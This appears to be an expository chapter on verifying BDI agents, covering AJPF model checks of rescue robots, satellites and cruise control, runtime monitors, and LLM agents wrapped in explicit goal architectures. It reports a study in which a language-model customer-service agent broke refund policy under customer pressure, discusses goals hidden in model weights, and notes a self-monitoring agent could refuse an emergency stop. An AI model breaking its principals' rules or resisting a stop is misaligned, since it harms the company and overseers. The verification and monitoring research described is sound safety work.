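| I f | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for f | Intentions and their plans |
| A f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it | Most recent action in the environment |
| P f | f is something an agent could perceive now | The Java program that stands in for the world |

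A belief doesn't need its own entry. The searcher has no entry `area_empty`, but it has a rule that the area is empty if it believes every square is empty. Once it has marked all nine squares empty, B area_empty is true.

The interpreter derives the goal base from the agent's intentions instead of storing it separately. When the checker or a guard needs the agent's goals, the interpreter collects them from the events in the intentions that record the adoption of a goal. The list of goals therefore cannot disagree with the intentions.

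The exact definition of A affects how one has to write the rule of warrant, which requires every action to serve a current goal. An action remains the last one until another action changes the environment. After a successful rescue, the lifter drops its goal, but lifting the human is still its last action. The formula

□( Aₗ lift(human) ⇒ Iₗ free(human) )

would therefore fail although the lifter did nothing wrong. One can fix this by requiring that the lifter either still have the goal or believe that it has achieved it:

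□( Aₗ lift(human) ⇒ ( Gₗ free(human) ∨ Bₗ free(human) ) )

The remaining symbols concern time. In this language, p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q eventually does. This is stronger than the U in the commitment strategies, which allowed p to continue for ever. R is weaker and means that one formula holds up to and including the moment when another becomes true, or for ever if that moment never comes. AJPF derives □ and ◇ from U and R.

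The language doesn't allow one B inside another. A user can check whether the searcher believes that a human is in (0,1), but not whether it believes that it believes this, or what it believes about the lifter's beliefs. The introspection axioms therefore can't be expressed in the language. This matters little for Gwendolen agents, which store no beliefs about beliefs unless a programmer adds them.

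### Proofs about the two robots

Dennis and colleagues first checked that the searcher leaves only for one of the two accepted reasons:

□( Bₛ can_leave ⇒ ( Bₛ found ∨ Bₛ area_empty ) )

The property is that whenever the searcher believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. AJPF confirmed this for every possible sequence of sensor readings, including those from a dead sensor. Even a searcher that misses the human and leaves satisfies the property, because it believes the area is empty.

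The second property is that the searcher looks everywhere if it sees nobody. The property language has no "for every square", so the formula lists all nine squares of the grid:

```
□ ¬Bₛ human  ⇒  (  ◇Bₛ at(0,0)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(0,1)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(0,2)
                 ∧  ◇Bₛ at(1,0)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(1,1)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(1,2)
                 ∧  ◇Bₛ at(2,0)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(2,1)  ∧  ◇Bₛ at(2,2)  )
```

AJPF proved that, in the three-by-three grid, if the searcher never believes it sees a human, it will at some point believe it is in each of the nine squares. A four-by-four grid would need a new check with a formula in sixteen parts.

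Both results are about the searcher's beliefs. To show that it actually finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world:

- **Sensors:** at every moment, the searcher believes that it sees a human if and only if the human is in its square.
- **Motors:** at every moment, the searcher believes that it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- **A stationary human:** the human stays in the same square throughout.

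The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the searcher never believes that it sees a human. By the nine-part property, it will at some time believe that it is in the human's square.
2. By the motor assumption, it really is in that square at that time. The human has not moved, so both are there.
3. By the sensor assumption, the searcher then believes that it sees a human, which contradicts step 1.
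4. So at some moment the searcher does believe that it sees a human. By the sensor assumption, the human is in its square at that moment, and the searcher has found them.

The Logics Workbench, an automatic prover, confirmed this argument for the same grid. A real search could still go wrong if the argument's assumptions fail. A dead sensor would invalidate step 3, and a human who crawls from an unchecked square into a checked one would invalidate step 2.

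If every reasoning cycle counts as a moment, the searcher's own code breaks the motor assumption, even if the motors are perfect. The searcher records its new position before it moves, so it has a false belief about where it is each time it changes squares. A theorem with a false assumption establishes nothing about the robot. For this argument, it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that after each move the robot is in the square where it believes it is. AJPF cannot find this kind of mistake, because users add the assumptions only after it has finished.

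For the lifter, Dennis and colleagues checked the formula from the first section:

Bₗ human(X,Y) ⇒ ◇( Iₗ free(human) ∨ Bₗ free(human) )

This means that once the lifter believes a human is in some square, it acquires the goal of freeing them and also selects a plan for that goal, unless it believes there is nothing left to do.

A stronger result would be that the lifter will eventually believe that the human is free. AJPF cannot prove this, because the lifter keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the square is clear, and in one possible run they never do. The result follows if we assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it will later believe that the rubble is clear. That assumption depends on the strength of the arm, the amount of rubble and the sensors, so someone would have to justify it by testing the machinery.

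Dennis and colleagues also used separate checks of the two robots to show how they behave as a team. The searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found a human, and a simpler lifter, which doesn't wait for its sensors, comes to believe that the human is free whenever it receives such a message. If messages always arrive, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter will later believe that the human is free. Checking the robots separately takes much less computation. If each robot had 1,000 possible states, checking them together could involve up to a million combinations, while checking them one at a time involves 2,000 states.

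### Verified choices and verified outcomes

An engineer would ideally prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. This requires a model of everything that could cause harm, including the rubble, the motors and other people. Dennis and colleagues propose proving □B¬bad instead, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This property concerns only the agent's beliefs.

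They paraphrase the new formula, □B¬bad, as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That describes a weaker formula, □¬B bad, which an agent with no beliefs at all would satisfy. □B¬bad requires the agent to believe that things are all right. In AJPF, B applies only to simple statements, so one has to express this with a belief such as `safe`. The safety properties that Dennis and colleagues prove for cars take the stronger form, in which the agent must believe `safe` before it does anything risky.

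Checking what the agent chooses given its beliefs, rather than what happens in the world, has practical advantages. The agent has finitely many choices, but those choices usually have infinitely many physical effects. The checker can supply every combination of sensor readings, so no one has to work out which are realistic, and a proved property holds for all of them. Assumptions about the world appear as separate formulas that people can read and dispute, instead of being hidden in a simulator's code. The approach also suits systems in which the agent replaces a human operator, because people can check whether the agent would make the same decision as the operator given the same information.

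In exchange, one gives up any guarantee about what happens. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, shows how much can go wrong with a robot that collects rubbish on a grid. Winikoff first argues informally that the robot's program will clean the whole grid. He measures the remaining work by adding up the rubbish the robot believes is in each square, plus half of what it is carrying. An unexplored square counts as one unit more than the largest possible amount. Exploring a square, picking up rubbish and dropping it in a bin all lower the total, since rubbish counts for half once the robot is carrying it and for nothing once it is in a bin. The robot never makes two moves in a row without doing one of these things, so the total must reach zero. At that point, the robot carries nothing and believes that every square is clean.

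Winikoff then ran the program with false beliefs about the grid. When the robot wrongly believed a square was clean, it never went there, and stopped with the rubbish still in it. When it wrongly believed a square contained rubbish, it kept trying forever to pick up rubbish that wasn't there. When it underestimated the rubbish in a square, its record of the amount could fall below zero, leaving it with no applicable plan, so it halted. In one case it recovered by luck, because the code used −1 to mean "unknown" and the robot explored the square again.

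A model checker could have found the endless loop if its modelled environment allowed pickup attempts to fail. In that run, the robot never comes to believe that the grid is clean, which violates the property that it eventually will. But a robot that stops early, falsely believing the grid is clean, satisfies that property, and only comparing its belief with the grid itself would reveal the error.

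A true statement about outcomes can be too weak to be useful. The ◇ operator sets no deadline, so a robot that frees the human after a week satisfies the formula for a successful rescue. Requiring success in every case is too strict, because some rescues are impossible. Winikoff suggests requiring the agent to succeed whenever some sequence of its actions would succeed, but points out that this is also too strict. If a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, some action would win the prize, but the agent can't know which.

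People also cause failures that no check of the agent's program would find. Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 accidental computer-related deaths up to 1992. Over 90% resulted from faulty interaction between people and computers, and no more than 3% from software errors. The figures are old and don't concern BDI agents, but they are a reason to check how people use a robot as well as how it decides.

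### Satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues also applied their method to a more realistic program, which controls satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The programmers wrote and tested the code before anyone planned to verify it.

Model checking revealed situations that the tests had missed. For instance, a thruster might break after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or the agent might repair a thruster and then receive a report that it was broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. The table shows some of the results for the corrected program, on a laptop with a dual-core processor:

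| Property | What could happen | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying succeed, the satellite will believe that it is holding its position | No thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, it will believe either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If planning, flying and repairs succeed, it will believe that it is holding its position | One particular thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
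| If all four satellites respond, their leader will believe that they have formed a line | One formation, no broken thrusters | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it will later believe they are in a line | Changing formations, no broken thrusters | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Dennis and colleagues could not extend the third check to all three thrusters. The property would have needed assumptions about repairing each thruster, and the resulting automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time. The running time also depends on both the number of states and how much logical reasoning the agent has to do in them.

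The checks also cover messages between satellites. A satellite reports that it is holding its assigned position only if it believes that it is. The leader's information about the formation therefore comes from sincere reports. These can still be wrong if a satellite's sensors are faulty, and Dennis and colleagues did not consider corrupted messages or hostile agents.

To keep the search manageable, they assumed that thinking takes no time, so new information arrives only when the agent acts. The results therefore don't cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan. They also chose the possible inputs by hand, and suggest automating this step so that nobody overlooks one.

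The cruise-control example shows how a proof about decisions can complement one about physics. Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover, KeYmaera, to show that cars avoid collisions if each accelerates freely only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. They calculated this distance from the cars' speeds, their braking power and the time they take to react. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows this rule but also has a goal, which is to drive at the speed limit. They then proved

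□( A accelerate ⇒ B safe )

so the agent never accelerates unless it believes that the distance is safe. In a second version, the agent changes lanes according to the British Highway Code, keeping left except to overtake. It moves right or left only if it believes that the move is safe. The agent's goals and its rules of the road therefore never override the safety rule. To conclude that the cars don't collide, one still has to assume that the agent believes `safe` only when the distance really is safe. Dennis and colleagues give no state counts or running times for these checks.

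In this example, the environment included cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. A faulty sensor might report this, even if it seems unrealistic. Including such cases makes a successful proof more general, but it also enlarges the search and can produce a counterexample that could never occur on the road.

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used Gwendolen and AJPF for a simulated taxi. They checked that when a collision is unavoidable, the taxi steers towards an obstacle that would cause little damage if there is one, and otherwise towards one that would cause moderate damage. The simulator supplies the damage level for each obstacle. A real taxi would have to estimate it from camera images, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

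### State explosion and faster checkers

AJPF takes minutes or hours to check even these small programs. When Dennis and colleagues added more agents to a simulated auction in their 2011 paper, the number of states grew exponentially. This growth, known as state explosion, affects all model checkers, because each new agent, sensor or belief multiplies the possible combinations.

AJPF also processes each state slowly, because a single step of the agent involves many Java instructions. In an earlier project, Bordini and colleagues translated an AgentSpeak program for two rubbish-collecting robots into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. SPIN covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds, or about 5,000 per second. When they translated the program into Java instead, the original Java PathFinder took 18 hours to cover 236,946 states. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the robot program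 in Gwendolen, and AJPF checked the same property with only 23,655 states but took 9 hours, processing less than one state per second.

SPIN is fast, but it requires translating the agent program, and the translation works only for a restricted version of AgentSpeak. Yang and Holvoet (2024) add in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that the translation is hard to understand. If it contains an error, SPIN's proof applies to a different program. A later approach combines the two tools by having AJPF run the real program once to generate all its states and then pass them to a faster checker. This avoids a handwritten translation, but generating the states is still slow, and the largest example had only 408 states.

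Yang and Holvoet designed their own language, vGOAL, so that a program could translate it into a model for a model checker. They argue in a written proof that this model behaves exactly like the original specification. Their test case is a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point, keep their batteries charged and stay out of each other's way. With one delivery goal per robot, the model had 1,799 states, and the whole process took about a minute and a half with the model checker NuSMV. With three goals per robot, the model had 45,743 states, and the process took more than seven hours.

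Almost 95% of those seven hours went into generating the model, and NuSMV needed only 24 minutes to check it, so a faster model checker would have made little difference. Yang and Holvoet instead check smaller problems first: each robot alone with all its goals, and then all three robots together with one goal each, in every combination. For the largest case, these eleven checks took 25 minutes in total. An error in any of them shows that the full system is faulty, but their theorem does not rule out errors in a system that passes all eleven.

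Other tools calculate how likely something is to go wrong, rather than whether it can. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents LISA, an agent design that a program can convert into a probabilistic model for the checker PRISM. The programmer specifies the probability of each sensor reading and of each action succeeding. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, chance alone determines what happens next, and PRISM can calculate the probability that the agent achieves a given result. If several plans can apply to the same event, the result also depends on which plan the agent chooses, so PRISM calculates the highest and lowest probabilities.

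This suits robots better than assuming that sensors always work, but the accuracy of the results depends on the probabilities that the programmer supplies. To keep the model small, LISA also treats goals as a kind of belief, because both can trigger plans. This makes the agent easier to verify but its goals less explicit. Someone who wanted to check that the agent's actions serve its goals would first have to identify which of its beliefs stand for goals.

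One can also prove a property from the rules of the language, without a search. Winikoff's argument about the rubbish robot is an informal proof of this kind, and it works for a grid of any size, whereas AJPF's result for the searcher covers only nine squares. In the early 2020s, Alexander Birch Jensen worked on formalising such proofs for GOAL agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. A machine-checked proof rules out gaps in the reasoning and can cover infinitely many states. But constructing one usually takes an expert, and a change to the agent's plans may require new steps, while a model checker can be run again overnight.

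## Checking the agent while it acts

A proof made before deployment covers every run that its environment model allows, but not possibilities that the modeller left out, which may still occur in the real world. A check on the running agent covers only one run, but that run happens in the real world, with the actual motors and sensors. The check also uses time and memory during the mission. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF, by contrast, doesn't affect the agent's performance because it works offline.

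What a runtime monitor, a program that watches the agent as it runs, can catch depends on the rule. A single event can break the cruise-control rule □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), so a monitor can report the breach at once. To prevent the breach, it must receive the command before the motors do, as in *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents. Otherwise the car is already accelerating when the monitor reports it. A monitor can detect a breach of a rule with ◇, such as that the searcher will eventually believe it may leave, only if someone adds a deadline, and only after the deadline passes. A run without breaches is weak evidence that the whole program is correct, because a faulty plan does no harm until something triggers it.

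### Comparing an action with its expected effects

To notice that an action has failed, an agent needs to know what the action should have done. The searcher's plans contain the command `move_to(0,1)` but no record of its intended effect. A capability description adds one, in the form {Pre} action {Post}. For a robot that patrols numbered waypoints, one description is

{at(0)} move(0,1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

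The precondition is that the robot is at waypoint 0. The postcondition is that it should stop believing it is there and start believing it is at waypoint 1. Some agent languages update the agent's beliefs from the postcondition, as if the action had worked. Gwendolen instead compares the postcondition with what the agent believes after the action.

The comparison is only useful if those beliefs come from the sensors. The searcher's plan adds `at(0,1)` before the robot moves, so the check would find the expected belief and record a success even if the robot never moved. The programmer would have to delete that step and let the sensors supply the belief.

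Physical actions also take time. In *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, Dennis and Fisher note that an action with a duration can fail in two ways, one of which requires the agent to abort it. Stringer therefore gives each action separate conditions for success, failure and abort. While an action runs, the agent suspends the intention that the action belongs to and works on others. If the action succeeds, the agent moves on to the next step, and if it fails, the agent tries it again. If the abort condition becomes true, the agent stops the action and doesn't retry it.

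Stringer's example is an inspection robot that drives down a hallway to photograph a fire exit, so a person can later check that the exit is clear. When the hallway is crowded, the robot's obstacle avoidance sometimes takes it to the entrance at the opposite end. The move succeeds if the robot reaches the exit and fails if it reaches the entrance, and the robot aborts the move after 300 seconds.

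Such conditions are easy to get wrong. Stringer writes the failure condition as not being at the fire exit, which is true from the moment the robot sets off. The example only works if failure means arriving at the entrance. The abort rule also causes a problem, because it removes the move from the intention but leaves the next step, taking the photograph. A robot that gave up halfway would then photograph whatever was in front of it. The worked example keeps the move in the intention after the abort, which prevents the misleading photograph but contradicts the rule.

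### Replacing an action that no longer works

Retrying an action is pointless if it has permanently stopped working. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an action start as "functional", become "suspect" when it fails and become "deprecated" when it fails repeatedly. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, also by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, built a version of this into Gwendolen. The agent keeps a fixed-length log of recent actions, and each action has a failure threshold.

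Suppose an obstacle appears between waypoints 0 and 1, and the robot's obstacle avoidance now takes it to waypoint 3. With a threshold of four, the log might look like this:

| Action | Change in beliefs | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(0,1) | −at(0), +at(1) | Success | |
| move(0,1) | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 1 |
| move(0,1) | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 2 |
| move(0,1) | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 3 |
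| move(0,1) | −at(0), +at(3) | Failure | 4 |

The agent now works out what the action does. It gives later failures more weight, adds up the weights for each result and adopts the result with the highest total as the new postcondition. Here all four failures left the robot at waypoint 3, so the agent now treats move(0,1) as going from waypoint 0 to waypoint 3. If the last two attempts had left the robot at waypoint 0, "no change" would have had the higher total, 7 to 3.

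The agent then asks a planner for a way to get from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, using the updated description and those of its other actions. The planner finds a route through waypoint 3, and the agent patches its plan:

```
before:  +!at(1) : { B at(0) } ← move(0,1), +!at(2)
after:   +!at(1) : { B at(0) } ← move(0,1), move(3,1), +!at(2)
```

The repaired plan works, but it is harder to read. It still contains the command move(0,1), whose purpose is now to reach waypoint 3. A reader can only learn this by looking up the new description.

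Stringer and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated patrol from waypoint 0 through 1, 2 and 3 to 4, in which move(0,1) took the robot to waypoint 2 instead of 1. The robot always had the four moves in its original plan. Each other move between waypoints was available with probability p, and they did ten runs for each value of p.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the map. The robot can reach waypoint 2 with the broken move, and 3 and 4 with its original moves. A patch therefore exists whenever it has at least one direct move to waypoint 1 from 2, 3 or 4. If each of these is available independently, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)³, which comes close to most of the results:

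| p | Runs with a successful patch, out of 10 | Runs in which a patch should exist, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 7 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 9 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 10 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 80% to 100% | 10 each | 9.9 to 10 |

The test suggests that the planner finds a detour when there is one. We learn little from it about how often a detour exists when a real robot fails, which Stringer and colleagues call an open question. For later simulations, including the hallway, Stringer reports an average 55% increase in agents completing their missions after every available action had failed.

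The main drawback is that the agent consults the planner only after repeated failures, so the robot has to fail four times before it changes anything. A rare but consistent failure may never reach the threshold, because newer entries push the old ones out of the log. The learning step also treats each set of belief changes as a unit, so if the robot sees a second robot on some trips, it counts "arrived at 3" and "arrived at 3 and saw a robot" as unrelated results.

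The method assumes accurate perception. A robot with a faulty position sensor would learn false descriptions of actions that work correctly, and then repair plans that didn't need repair.

A patch can also make a later step fail. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that has the effects of the failed action, but the sequence may have other effects too. Suppose the lifter's usual route to the human is blocked, and the only detour leads through water that disables its arm. The patched plan would get the lifter to the right square, but the lifter would be unable to lift.

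Any patch, even a harmless one, leaves the plan library unverified. Stringer and colleagues suggest running the checker, AJPF, again while the robot is idle, but it is too slow when the robot needs its new plan immediately. They also consider proving in advance that the agent is safe whatever short sequence replaces an action, but this would make the search unwieldy. For systems such as drones, where learning from failure isn't safe, the 2020 proposal recommends a controlled stop instead.

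### Watching the assumptions behind a proof

The action log covers only what the agent does, but proofs also rest on assumptions about people, such as drivers. Consider a cruise-control agent with four perceptions: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. A model checker that tries every combination has 16 to consider each time the agent reads its sensors. Assuming that nobody brakes and accelerates at once leaves 12, and the reduction multiplies over a run. But if the agent has a fault that appears only when the driver presses both pedals, the proof will succeed because the checker never tries that case, and the car will still fail when a driver does it.

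Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, address this by having the user write each assumption once, in a restricted form of English:

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it does not believe driver_brakes
```

Their software uses this text to generate both the environment model for AJPF and a monitor for the running car. If the monitor detects both pedals down, it reports that the car has left the conditions covered by the proof. Users can also state that one belief must come before another, or that an action causes a belief. An earlier version, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), generated the model and the monitor from a more technical notation for sequences of events.

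Ferrando and colleagues used the pedals only as a motivating example. In their experiment, they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car doesn't reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated. They checked that once the car has believed it is safe, from then on it always believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The assumptions reduced the number of states AJPF needed from 7,378 to 2,947, and the time from 12 minutes 7 seconds to 4 minutes 33 seconds.

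They then changed the agent so that it no longer overrides the driver. The property is false for this version, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can stop the car from ever braking. AJPF proved the property under the assumption that drivers don't do this. In a simulator, Ferrando and colleagues could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

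For the assumption about safe acceleration, the monitor needs only three states. The table leaves out events that change nothing:

| Current state | Permitted change | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Not safe, driver not accelerating | It becomes safe | Driver accelerates |
| Safe, driver not accelerating | Driver accelerates, or it stops being safe | None |
| Safe, driver accelerating | Driver stops accelerating | It stops being safe |

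The last row shows that the assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it also rules out the car in front braking while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, which is common on real roads. The assumption about the speed limit is odd too, since a cruise control is meant to reach the speed limit without the driver pressing the accelerator. If it did so before the driver had ever accelerated, it would set off the monitor, and the proof would not cover that drive. A monitor is useful during testing for exposing assumptions like these.

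The monitor took about half a millisecond on average to process an event, however long the run, and had almost no effect on memory use. This overhead is low enough to leave the monitor running after deployment. When it raises an alarm, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system. The alarm means only that the proof no longer applies, and there may be very little time left to act on it.

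The monitor receives the same perceptions as the agent. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that conditions are safe, the monitor accepts the report. For the same reason, it could not check the assumptions in the proof about the search robot. One such assumption is that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square. Checking these assumptions would require an independent source of information, such as a second sensor.

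*Varanus* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) reuses specifications in a similar way. It monitors running systems against specifications in CSP, a notation that engineers usually use for proofs before deployment.

### Rules that an agent applies to itself

If an agent learns new behaviour, or if other agents can join and leave its team, its designer can't list in advance everything it will encounter. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes giving such agents rules about their own actions and reasoning, which the agents check as they run.

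Some of these rules permit or block single actions. When the agent attempts an action, its interpreter looks for `solve` and `solve_not` rules that mention it. The action goes ahead only if any `solve` rule for it succeeds and no `solve_not` rule does. A lifter could have a `solve_not` rule against lifting while a siren is sounding. In Costantini's example, the agent may act only if the action is allowed and ethical for its present role and context. It may shoot an opponent in a video game, though perhaps not while small children are watching. The designer has to supply the definition of "ethical", either by writing it or by having the agent learn it.

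Other rules cover a period of time. Costantini's temporal constraints require that something be true at some moment, at every moment or at no moment between two points in time. The designer can add events that trigger the check, later events that make it irrelevant, and a repair if the agent breaks the rule. A constraint for the lifter might have these parts:

- **Trigger:** at moment m, a message arrives that a human is in some square.
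- **Requirement:** at some moment between m and m + 50, the lifter intends to free the human.
- **Exception:** a siren sounds in the meantime.
- **Repair:** call a human rescue crew.

This is the rule of follow-through with a deadline, which makes a breach detectable. Costantini doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another, so the trigger has to express "whenever". A repair can also change the agent itself, for instance by replacing one of its software components.

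The agent interrupts its other activities to make these checks, and the designer decides how often. Checking more often slows the agent down but catches breaches sooner. Someone also has to think of each constraint, and Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime checks.

The metacognitive loop, which Costantini discusses as related work, is more ambitious than the action log, which counts failures but doesn't identify their causes. The agent continuously checks whether events match its expectations, assesses the cause of any violation and chooses a response. The hallway robot would notice that it had arrived at the entrance, work out whether a crowd or a faulty wheel was to blame, and then wait or call a technician. But the loop reacts only to violated expectations, so it would miss the searcher's dead sensor, because the searcher finds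 nobody in a square where it didn't particularly expect anyone. Costantini prefers to monitor only the aspects of the agent that the designer considers relevant to safety.

### Who checks the monitor

Costantini deliberately makes the checks part of the agent, which lets them refer to its goals and plans, whereas the monitor of Ferrando and colleagues receives only perceptions and actions. An internal check could establish whether the lifter was lifting rubble to free the human, which an external monitor could not determine from the lift alone.

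But an internal check shares the agent's weaknesses. It relies on the agent's beliefs, even when they are false, and stops working if the interpreter does. If the agent learns its definition of "ethical", it can also change the standard by which it judges itself. Costantini sees an advantage in this, because the agent could refuse to carry out built-in behaviour that violated rules it had learned for the situation. But an agent that had learned a bad rule could also refuse an emergency stop.

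A second internal monitor would need checking too. If the monitoring rules are fixed, a model checker can include them and the repairs they make in its search before deployment. If the rules can change, it is probably better to use a small external monitor that can read the agent's goals and intentions but that the agent cannot modify, much like Amin's gate for self-modifying programs. The monitor can read the goals and intentions because the architecture represents them explicitly.

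People still have to check the external monitor. Generating it from the same text as the environment model helps, because real events will eventually set off the monitor if the assumptions are too strict, while assumptions that are looser than necessary only make the proof cover extra cases. The remaining risk is an error in translating the text into the model and monitor. When Ferrando and colleagues generated a model without any assumptions, AJPF found the same 7,378 states as in their handwritten model. This is some evidence that the generated model is right, though it doesn't test the monitor.

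### Predicting the outcome before choosing a plan

An agent might avoid some failures by predicting them. With a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings, it can calculate how likely it is to achieve a goal, which the searcher's data don't show. Izzo and colleagues propose that their LISA agents use the PRISM model in this way during a mission. When several plans apply, the agent sets the model to match its current beliefs, calculates how likely each plan is to succeed and chooses the most promising. It could also turn the results into beliefs, which would then trigger other plans.

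Izzo and colleagues use the example of an unmanned boat that searches an area of sea for mines. If it has missed some spots, it can go back at once or finish the rest of the area first. The model of the boat had 270,268 states. On a laptop, PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and 1.9 seconds to answer a query. PRISM calculated that the boat had at least a 63.6% chance of completing its mission within 100 model steps, whichever plans it chose. The researchers measured these times but did not test a boat that used the answers to make its choices.

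The agent only has to build the model once, and a slow boat can wait two seconds for an answer. A car at motorway speed would travel about 60 metres in that time, and it would need a separate answer for every plan it compared.

The predictions are only as accurate as the designers' probabilities, as in checks before deployment. For the boat, these included a 50% chance that the sea would become too rough and a 60% chance that the human operators would then tell it to continue. An action log could provide measured success rates for the boat's own actions, but the agent would have to rebuild the model to use them.

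The agent also has to allow for its own later decisions. Because these are still open, PRISM gives a range of probabilities for each plan, and one plan can have the higher minimum while another has the higher maximum. Suppose going back at once has a 60% to 70% chance of success, and going back later has a 50% to 90% chance. A cautious boat would turn round now, while one that counted on making good choices later would carry on. The designer has to decide which way the boat should behave.

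## Language models inside explicit architectures

The searcher can do only what its programmer wrote plans for. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can draft a plan for a situation nobody foresaw, so developers have built many agents around such models. The model receives a description of the task and of what has happened so far, and produces text that a program turns into actions, such as a database query or a payment. These actions are known as tool calls.

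Many of these agents describe the world in text. Agiollo and Omicini argue that one can treat this text as a BDI agent's belief base. A person can read it that way, but the agent can't test it as it would test a belief base. The searcher's guard `~B human(Here)` only checks whether an entry exists. A model answering the same question from a page of notes has to interpret them, and its answer may change with their wording. Agiollo and Omicini also take up a warning from Ricci and colleagues about "eliminativism", in which developers drop notions such as belief and goal because the model seems to work without them.

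### Three places for a goal

Suppose a language model takes over the lifter's planning. The robot's goal could then be in three places:

- **A store outside the model.** A program holds the entry `free(human)` and uses it to decide which of the model's plans to accept and when to stop.
- **The prompt.** The text that the model receives includes the sentence "Your goal is to free the human."
- **The model's weights.** Training may have made the model pursue something else, such as finishing quickly or pleasing whoever grades its work. No entry records this.

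If the program merely copies the entry `free(human)` into the prompt, the store adds nothing to what the prompt already does.

People can read a goal or rule in a prompt, and editing it can change what the model does, but it doesn't predictably determine the model's actions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer service agents whose prompts contained the company's policy. One rule required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal and insisted when told about the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, tried to make the PayPal refund. On ordinary tasks, where no customer was trying to break the rules, the same model violated the policy 7% of the time in retail and 30% of the time in airline service.

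Training that rewarded satisfying customers might explain the refund, but so might a failure to apply the rule. An observer can't look up which it was, and has to infer a trained goal from behaviour, as with the robot that drives to the exit every evening.

### A model that drafts and a program that decides

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, keeps the BDI structure and limits the model to making proposals. The model may suggest beliefs, such as a summary or hypothesis, and draft plans. The surrounding program adopts, commits to, monitors and revises them according to explicit rules. Nowaczyk's example is an imagined agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles:

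1. An alert reports that a vehicle is too hot. A component outside the model, the goal manager, creates the goal of diagnosing the fault.
2. The model drafts a hypothesis, that recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It also drafts a plan: fetch detailed temperature maps, simulate the battery, and if the risk is too high, reduce the vehicle's power and ask the operator to schedule a service stop.
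3. A verifier checks the hypothesis against known failure modes and the plan against policy.
4. A router turns the steps into calls to particular tools, each with narrow permissions. The agent may read data and run simulations, but the only physical commands it can give are reversible and capped. A gateway checks the parameters of each call and runs the simulation.
5. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a supervisor authorises the power reduction. If any check fails, it takes no physical action and calls a human.

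Nowaczyk treats an intention as a contract with preconditions, invariants and postconditions. For the power reduction, the precondition might be that the simulated risk is above the limit, the invariant that the vehicle keeps reporting its temperature, and the postcondition that the temperature has fallen within ten minutes. Once the program has adopted the intention, it carries out the steps unless something such as new evidence or a broken precondition makes it reconsider. If the temperature does not fall, the program can register the failure without calling the model.

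Much of the earlier machinery survives in this design. The goal, the adopted plan and the conditions for dropping it are all records outside the model, so a program can check warrant and follow-through. One can even verify the fixed part in advance. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, describe a system called AgentVerify that treats the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs inside a machine with a fixed set of states. This is how AJPF treats a sensor. A checker could use the same approach to prove

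□( A reduce_power ⇒ B risk_high )

for every plan the model might ever draft.

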